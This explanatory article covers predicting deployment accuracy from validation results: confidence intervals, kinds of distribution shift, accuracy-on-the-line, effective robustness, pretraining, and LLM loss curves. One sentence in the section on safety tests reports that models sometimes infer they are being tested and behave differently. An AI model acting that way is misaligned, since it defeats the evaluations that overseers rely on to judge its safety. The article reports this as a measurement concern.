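# Predicting deployment failures from in-distribution validation results

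## What a validation score promises, and what has to be forecast

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. To build a spam filter, developers collect emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the marks. Those emails are the training data, and the mark on each one is its label. After release, the filter sorts the deployment data, which are new, unlabeled emails from new senders. The developers want to know in advance how often it will misfile them.

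A model can score well on its training data by memorising the answers, so developers hold some labelled data back to test it. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the basic version of this holdout method, in which developers split the labelled data at random, fit the model on about two thirds of it and test it on the rest. The share of held-out examples the model gets right is its validation accuracy. Many teams keep two held-out sets, one for choosing among versions of a model and one that they use only at the end. A team that tries fifty versions and keeps the top scorer has partly selected for luck, so the winning score tends to be too high.

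The distribution of a data source gives the probability of drawing each possible example from it. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A safety test for a chatbot often has no training set of its own, in which case ID refers to further prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

### The margin of error on one score

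Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly. If the questions are independent random draws from their source, another 1,000 draws would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much the score typically varies between such samples. For right-or-wrong answers it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.0069. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots), gives a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That puts the accuracy on the whole source between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent. If the test were repeated many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

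Quadrupling the number of questions halves the width of the interval. The formula fails for scores near 0 or 100 percent; a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 would give an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation, avoids this problem. For 950 out of 1,000, it gives about 93.5 to 96.3 percent, nearly the same as the formula.

Whether the test questions are independent matters more than the choice of formula. Some tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test of this kind, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he accounted for the grouping. Ignoring the grouping would therefore make the score look about three times as precise as it was.

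The interval also depends on what population the questions are assumed to represent. Miller treats them as a sample from an imaginary, infinite population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, on the wider universe of similar questions. "Similar" here means similar to those in the test, so a thousand more questions from the same source would narrow the interval around the ID accuracy but wouldn't measure accuracy on the questions users will ask. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that a low test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution.

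### How deployment data come to differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to validate a model and the data the model receives later. Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its label. A data source can then be described by p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each label is given the input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) classifies shifts by which of these changes.

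In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the labels stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the members of each class look the same as before. During an epidemic, for example, the share of patients with a disease may rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 while its symptoms stay the same.

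Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups between validation and deployment. For example, developers might test a dictation program on a set of recordings, 10 percent of them from speakers with a strong regional accent, and then sell it where 30 percent of customers have that accent.

Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same input has a different right answer. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that has learned one region's word will be wrong in another.

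A developer can tell from unlabelled deployment data that cartoons have started to arrive, but cannot detect a pure concept shift that way. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". A previously perfect classifier would then be wrong every time, and nobody could tell without new labels. Any method that forecasts OOD accuracy from unlabelled data therefore needs some assumption about how the two sources are related.

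Real cases often mix several kinds. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored very well on a held-out third of those samples.

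Releasing a model can itself cause a shift. If a lender uses a model that favors applicants in Oxford shoes because they have repaid their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, applicants will soon start wearing Oxfords without becoming any better at repaying.

### A limit on the gap

There is a classical guarantee for shifted data. Let D be the validation distribution, D′ the deployment distribution, and acc_D(f) the accuracy of model f on D. Then

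|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One common choice is the total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of labelled examples. With that choice the proof is short. The examples that f answers correctly are one such set. Its probability under D is acc_D(f) and its probability under D′ is acc_D′(f), so the two accuracies cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all sets.

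The dictation program shows how little this settles. Speakers with the accent go from 10 to 30 percent of the recordings. If nothing else changes, and every recording belongs clearly to one group, the distance is 0.2. A program with 95 percent validation accuracy must then score between 75 and 100 percent in use. Now take two programs that both score 95 percent:

| | Accuracy, accented speakers | Accuracy, other speakers | Validation accuracy | Accuracy in use |
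|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 50% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Program B | 100% | 94.4% | 95% | 96.1% |

Both programs satisfy the bound, but one loses ten points and the other gains one, and neither the validation score nor the distance can be used to tell which will do which. A third program with 93 percent accuracy on both groups would have scored lower than A in validation but eight points higher in use. Miller and colleagues point out that, in general, such bounds limit how far a model can stray from equal accuracy on both sources but don't predict a trend within that range. The bounds closely determine OOD accuracy only when it is almost the same as ID accuracy.

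Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version of the bound with a separate term for changes in the labelling rule. They also point out two problems with the total variation distance: it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it inflates the bound by counting differences on every possible set of inputs, including sets that could not be the errors of any model of the kind in question.

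Ben-David and colleagues' replacement distance counts only the sets of inputs on which two models of the chosen type could disagree. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled data, in practice by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance. The resulting bound still includes the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve on the two sources. They assume this error is small, but checking the assumption would require labelled deployment data. Even if it holds, the bound is only an upper limit on the deployment error, so a developer could not use it as a forecast.

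### The probit scale

Researchers can measure many models on both sources and look for a pattern instead of deriving a limit. When each model is plotted as a point on suitable axes, the points often fall close to a straight line. Percentages make awkward axes because they stop at 0 and 100 and a point of accuracy means more near the top. Going from 50 to 59 percent removes fewer than one in five errors, while going from 90 to 99 percent removes nine in ten.

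The probit scale stretches differences between accuracies near 0 or 100 percent. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28, and 99 percent becomes 2.33. The step from 90 to 99 percent is therefore 1.04 units, while the step from 50 to 59 percent is only 0.23. Miller and colleagues found that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is substantially closer to linear on this scale than on the ordinary accuracy scale.

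Anyone reading such a plot has to convert probit units back to percentages before judging the size of a loss. A drop of one unit takes a model at 99 percent to about 91 percent, and a model at 50 percent to about 16 percent.

### Order, rate and rare failures

A developer may want to know which of two models will do better in deployment, how often a model will fail on average, or how often one rare and serious failure will occur. Evidence that is good enough to answer one of these questions can be useless for another.

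Choosing between models requires only their ranking. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75, 70 and 65 percent. If every estimate is off by ten points in the same direction, the ranking is still correct, even though the estimates are poor forecasts. Sampling error is also easier to handle when both models answer the same questions. If one model scores 95 percent and another 94 percent on 1,000 questions, the difference has a margin of error of about two points when calculated from the two scores separately. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces that margin, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

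There is good evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets better than accuracies do. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of this with ImageNet, the image collection that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets. But on tests that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

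Knowing which model is better is not enough to forecast its average failure rate. A bank may know that model B is better than model A but not whether B will mishandle 2 percent of its customers' requests or 10 percent, and it may need that number to decide whether to use either model. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, note that a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy helps to pick a model but does not give its actual OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data to fit the line.

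A test may contain no examples of a rare failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of ChatGPT conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003 percent, or 3 cases in 100,000. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no cases about 97 percent of the time, but a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce 3,000 cases daily. A clean test does put an upper limit on the failure rate, but with 1,000 conversations that limit is far above 3 in 100,000.

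### Safety tests and ordinary use

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually runs safety evaluations. Each consists of a set of prompts and a grader, human or automated, that marks every reply as acceptable or as a defined failure, such as forbidden sexual content or a lie about which tools the model has used. According to Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, the industry generally relies on a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real user prompts picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. The prompts are rarely a random sample of what users type.

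Oversampling rare but dangerous requests is sensible in a stress test. Even if only one user in a million will ask for help with a dangerous weapon, the developer should find out how the model responds without waiting for the request to appear in a random sample. But by oversampling, the developer deliberately creates a large subpopulation shift between the test and deployment.

The failure rate in use is the sum, over every kind of request, of that kind's share of all requests times the failure rate on it. A safety test estimates some of those failure rates but not the shares. Suppose a model fails on 30 percent of hostile prompts in a test, and such prompts make up 1 in 10,000 real requests. They would cause 3 failures in every 100,000 requests. If the model also fails on 1 in 5,000 ordinary requests, in some way that no test prompt covers, that adds about 20 more. Even an exact 30 percent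 figure would therefore be of little use for predicting the total.

Williams and colleagues add that test suites may not cover the full range of use, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. When the researchers check forecasts against what happened after release, they score direction (whether a failure became more or less common than with the previous model) separately from calibration (how close the predicted rate was to the real one). They consider calibration the more ambitious target, since a forecaster who gets the rates right will also get the directions right.

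## How accuracy on shifted data follows validation accuracy

On many of the shifts that researchers have measured, models with the same validation accuracy lose about the same amount of accuracy, and the loss is often large. In theory, two such models could perform very differently on the shifted data.

### Two rebuilt test sets

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The team made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds, and tried to avoid any shift from the originals. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years, and the team wanted to see whether the models would score as well on new ones. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original dataset was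 drawn from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions.

Every model scored lower on the new images. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, and a much weaker model's fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. Sampling error could explain only about one percentage point of each drop.

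The ranking hardly changed. The ImageNet model in first place dropped to third, the one in fourth place rose to first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. Straight lines described the accuracies well, in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old test images, the latest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the new set to a difference between the two distributions, though they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every score on the old set by a similar amount.

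They also found a likely source of that difference. For each candidate ImageNet photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. Their main test set matched the original as closely as possible on this measure, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original. On a second set, limited to photographs that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, the drop was 3.2 points. On a third, made of the most frequently picked photographs, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet this choice in data cleaning moved average accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet. Within each set, though, the models' accuracy was still close to a linear function of their accuracy on the original.

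### The same pattern on other shifts

Miller and colleagues set out to learn how common these lines are. For each pair of data sources, they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on the first source, varying the design, the training method, the random starting point and the amount of data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first source and on data from the second.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, both on the probit scale.

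They trained more than 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 evaluations. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
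|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (the rebuilt test set) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt test set) | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
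| iWildCam animal photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite and wildlife rows most resemble deployment. A company that sells software for satellite images will use it on images from later years than its training data, and a conservation group will put cameras in new places. The models' accuracies lay very close to the line for the satellite images and were much more scattered around it for the animals. Some shifts gave no usable line, including the shift between hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

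Accuracy can fall on shifted data even when R² is high. ImageNet models lose more than ten percentage points on ImageNet-V2, but the size of the loss can be predicted from their validation accuracy.

Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 and its second remake, CIFAR-10.2. They changed the size of the models and the settings of the learning algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1 to 80 percent of the images. In each case the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, only moved a model up the line. A large network that has barely started training and a small one that has finished will therefore have about the same OOD accuracy if their ID accuracies match. The tests gave the same result on four other shifts, including the satellite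 images.

Miller and colleagues conjecture that, where the fit is tightest, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained only on the ID data with standard methods. That would be an excellent forecast for a model with 80 percent accuracy, but if the line predicts 99 percent, the failure rate could be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent.

### Reading a forecast off the line

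Baek and colleagues fitted the line for neural networks on CIFAR-10.1 and obtained

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.216.

Suppose a new network has an ID accuracy of 95 percent. On the probit scale that is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.842 gives 1.385, and subtracting 0.216 leaves 1.169. The share of a standard bell curve to the left of 1.169 is 0.879, so the forecast is about 88 percent. The same steps for other accuracies give:

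| ID accuracy | Forecast OOD accuracy | Points lost | Errors grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.6% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 87.9% | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 95.9% | 3.1 | 4.1 |

More accurate models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on the shifted data, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. A developer who has measured one error in 100 on validation data should expect about one in 25 on the shifted data. That is a loss of only three points but a fourfold increase in errors, so the last column is more useful to someone who cares about failures.

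The scores that Recht and colleagues published provide a rough check on the formula. One of their networks scored 93.0 percent on the old test set and 84.9 on the new one, where the formula predicts 84.8. Another fell from 95.9 to 89.7, and the formula predicts 89.4. Their best model scored 98.4 percent on the old set and 95.5 on the new one, where the formula predicts 94.4. That prediction is only about one point too low, but it overstates the error rate by about a quarter (5.6 percent instead of 4.5).

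### Effective robustness

A common line changes what it means to call a model robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but most of its advantage has gone. To separate robustness from general quality, they compare each model with what the line predicts for its ID accuracy. Effective robustness is

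ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β is the prediction from a line fitted to ordinary models. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, a model with 90 percent ID accuracy should score 80.6 percent on the shifted data. If it scores 84, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Developers had used techniques meant to increase robustness, such as training on distorted images, in 86 of the models. On new datasets of natural photographs, most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness. The clearest gains were small and came from training on much larger and more varied data: 2.1 points for one network, 1.5 for a group trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for a network trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection. Another network trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness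 of −0.23 points.

For a developer, such results mean that a technique presented as a robustness improvement will usually change the forecast of accuracy on shifted data only by changing in-distribution accuracy.

Effective robustness can also go up when a model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with random guessing moves it off the line. If the CIFAR-10 network with 95 percent ID and 87.9 percent OOD accuracy guesses randomly on half the images, its accuracies fall to about 52.5 and 49 percent. The line predicts only 43.5 percent OOD accuracy at 52.5 percent ID accuracy, so the worse model has an effective robustness of more than five points. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a technique raises OOD accuracy compared with the same model without it. In one test on video frames, networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels averaged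 6.7 points of effective robustness, but this training lowered the accuracy of networks of one standard design on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

### How pretraining can put models on another line

Most developers now start with a model pretrained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on data for their own task. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining changes the line on only some datasets. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet scored higher on both ID and OOD data but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new camera positions on the ground but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

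Pretrained models can also work zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task's own data. ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes, so Miller and colleagues could apply ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10 images. These models still lost accuracy on the remake, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original CIFAR-10 images, and part from the new images being harder for current models.

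CLIP, the best-known zero-shot image model, classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, note that CLIP models lose about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. To find out why, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the captions, as CLIP does, and others on the class labels, using the same photographs for both. The caption-trained models roughly followed the usual ImageNet line, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP owes its robustness almost entirely to its more varied training images.

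Fine-tuning can remove the advantage. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that fitting a classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points. However, average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly, and almost all of the effective robustness disappeared. Anyone using the old line to forecast the effect of that gain would have predicted a clear improvement on shifted data.

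ImageNet also may not have been the right validation set for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. In a plot of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models looked more robust, but using held-out YFCC images as the validation set instead made the ImageNet models look more robust. Each group did unexpectedly well on the shifted data only because its validation score was low, having been measured on the kind of data the other group was trained on.

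Shi and colleagues address this by predicting OOD accuracy from both validation scores at once, which turns the line into a plane. They tested this on models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a set of images and captions from the web) or on both. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, predictions from ImageNet accuracy alone missed by 9.2 points on average, and predictions from both scores missed by 1.3. Averaged over four shifts, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6 points to zero. The plane was less accurate for some LAION models that others had trained and that were not used to fit it. These still scored 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R. The method also requires knowing what data every model was trained on, which many companies keep secret.

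### What counts as in-distribution for a language model

A language model learns during pretraining to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. When that text covers much of the web, it is hard to say what would be OOD, but some data still can be, as an example from images shows. CLIP correctly classified only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset, and did worse than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. A search of its 400 million training images found almost nothing that resembled those digits.

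Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for an equivalent of accuracy-on-the-line in language models. They had no matched pairs of ID and OOD datasets, so they compared held-out web text with question-answering tests. Instead of accuracy they used loss, which is low when a model gives the correct text a high probability. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), the two losses followed a curve of the form

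L_test ≈ K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test.

L_val is the loss on held-out text, and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. E_val and E_test are the lowest values of these losses that a model with that pretraining data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The pretraining data largely determined the curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in, or the settings of the learning algorithm made almost no difference. Even replacing Llama, which uses the same transformer design as most chatbots, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, had little effect. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters, tiny by current standards, after training on about 8 billion tokens each.

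| Model | Pretraining text | Average validation loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for educational value, and C4 is a more general sample of the web. The two Llama models have the same validation loss but very different test losses. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A developer who changed the pretraining data but kept using the old curve would have predicted test loss poorly.

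A model's loss can also improve without its failure rate falling. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their curve fitted a Mamba model's improving loss on a set of science questions, even though the model never answered them better than chance.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often validation loss predicts test scores. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation in only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, as loss improved, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The relation also depended on the validation text. With loss measured on C4 text, models pretrained on the RedPajama collection reached good scores on one reading-comprehension test at a higher loss than models pretrained on C4. With loss measured on computer code, the order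 was reversed. Results also varied between research groups, with one group's models improving smoothly on the same set of common-sense questions where another's did not.

Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* reports that pretraining loss fell steadily as training data grew from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, but did not predict performance on some tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* argues that an average loss discards too much information. It proposes a neural network that predicts a model's later test scores from its loss on each token and its earlier scores on the same tests. This method needs labelled results on the target task from the start.

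### What it takes to fit the line

Fitting the line requires labelled examples from the shifted source and several models to test on them. Baek and colleagues point out that without those labels, a developer looking only at accuracies can't tell whether they follow a line.

A developer with labelled deployment data can measure the current model directly. They can then use the line to estimate the next model's OOD accuracy without testing it on the shifted data. This saves work when there are many versions to compare, as long as the deployment source stays the same and the new model has similar pretraining.

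The models used to fit the line also need a wide range of accuracies. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, networks with ID accuracies of 94 and 95 percent should score 86.3 and 87.9 percent on the shifted data. With 2,000 labelled images, the margin of error on each score is about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the difference between them, so a line through just these two networks could be far too steep or too flat. Lourie and colleagues saw a similar problem in language models. One group's results on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend, apparently because the models' losses were too close together, while another group's results covered a wider range and did show one. A company with three recent releases of similar quality has the same problem. It could add weaker models with little extra work by saving checkpoints during training or by training on less data, since models made in these ways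 usually fall on the same line. But the next release will often be better than every model in the fit, so the company will have to extrapolate to forecast its accuracy.

Predicting accuracy from a line fitted to a similar shift is risky too. Miller and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds a linear relationship on one shift can reasonably expect one on related shifts, but the slope and intercept can differ. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both remakes of the same test set, and Baek and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear fit for each. For a network with 95 percent validation accuracy, the lines predict 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 84 percent on CIFAR-10.2.

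## Why a line appears, and what it depends on

A line fitted on one distribution shift can be wrong for another, so a forecaster needs to know what produces it. One explanation is based on the geometry of the data, and another on the mistakes that models share.

### A line from two round clouds

Miller and colleagues derive a line in a simplified setting. Each input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a point μ, and inputs of class −1 around −μ. The scatter is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so each class forms a round cloud.

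A linear classifier has a list of weights θ. It multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For inputs of class +1, the total has a mean of θ·μ and a standard deviation of ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The share of totals above zero is the accuracy:

ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

By symmetry, class −1 gives the same result. The probit accuracy is therefore just θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).

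The shift then changes the clouds:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

An α below 1 brings the two clouds closer together, and a γ above 1 makes them wider. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the centres move along it. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The term with α/γ is a straight line that is the same for every linear classifier. The rest depends on how far the classifier's direction overlaps with Δ. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, and the overlap is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier fixed before Δ is drawn deviates from the line by at most

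(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95 percent ID accuracy drops from 1.645 to 1.151 on the probit scale, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5 percent. The table shows the error term for β = 0.5 and σ = 10^−1.5 (about 0.032), the values in the paper's simulation, with μ of length 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Dimensions d | Largest deviation, in probit units | OOD accuracy when the line predicts 87.5% |
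|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.30 | 0.1% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 76.5% to 94.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 84.5% to 90.1% |

The bound is useless at 100 dimensions but fairly tight at 100,000. It grows slowly with the number of classifiers: at 100,000 dimensions, covering 1,000 of them at once raises it only from 0.14 to 0.23. In the simulation, two kinds of linear classifier followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests (which combine many decision trees) also followed it, although the proof doesn't cover those two methods.

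The theorem predicts the height of the line less well. In a two-class setting, a classifier that guesses will still be guessing after the shift, so the line has to pass through 50 percent on both axes, but measured lines often miss that point. For ImageNet-V2, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. The slope alone would lower a network's accuracy from 80 percent to 78.7 percent, and the intercept lowers it further to 68.7 percent. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the intercept, which the theorem sets to zero. This doesn't refute the theorem, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of two, but nobody could have used the theorem to forecast the loss.

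An earlier sketch by Recht and colleagues does produce an intercept. They give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and assume that the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v, the model's probit accuracy is (s − m)/√(v² + 1). For two test sets, this gives a line with

slope = √(v₁² + 1)/√(v₂² + 1) and intercept = (m₁ − m₂)/√(v₂² + 1).

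A test set that is harder on average lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it. Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation. The difficulties must be inferred from the accuracies, so the formula can describe a line but not forecast one. The formula also assumes that each model has a single skill that carries over to both test sets, which is much of what needs explaining.

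### Removing the assumptions

The Gaussian derivation is more useful for showing how a line can fail. It requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues broke this condition by picking one classifier and moving the class centres directly against it, with Δ only 3 percent of its usual length. With the values above, that lowers that classifier's probit accuracy by 0.47. If its ID accuracy were 95 percent, its accuracy under the shift would be about 75 percent instead of 87.5. A random shift of full length typically moves a classifier only about 0.05 units off the line, so the direction of a shift can matter far more than its size.

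Pretraining can also make the classifier depend on Δ, this time in a way that helps on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third source, whose class centres had moved partly in the same direction as those of the shifted data. The classifiers did better on the shifted data and worse on the original data. For each amount of extra data, they fell roughly on a separate line, much as pretrained models did on the wildlife photographs. The theorem does not guarantee these new lines, because the classifiers are no longer independent of the shift.

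The clouds must also keep their shape. A covariance matrix records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the noise has covariance Σ, a classifier's probit accuracy is θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ). Adding plain noise of variance s² to every measurement divides this by

√(1 + s²‖θ‖²/(θᵀΣθ)).

That factor is the same for all classifiers only if the clouds were round before the shift. Suppose some measurements have a noise variance of 0.005 and others 0.5, and the shift adds 0.125 to each. The variance becomes 26 times as large for a classifier that uses only the less noisy measurements, but 1.25 times as large for one that uses only the noisier ones. If both had 90 percent ID accuracy, the first would fall to about 60 percent and the second to about 87 percent. In a simulation of this kind, the classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on large weights were the ones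 that did well after the shift.

If the shift instead multiplies the whole covariance matrix by one number, every classifier's probit accuracy changes by the same factor and the relationship is linear again. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. They measured the accuracy of one collection of CIFAR-10 models on test images with Gaussian noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, and the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they used noise of similar magnitude with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

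This is good evidence that covariance matters, since the models and the original images were the same in both tests. But it does not show that the theory can reliably predict which shifts produce lines. Miller and colleagues could not explain why artificial fog gives a near-perfect line on CIFAR-10 while plain noise does not. They also found that each type of image corruption gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

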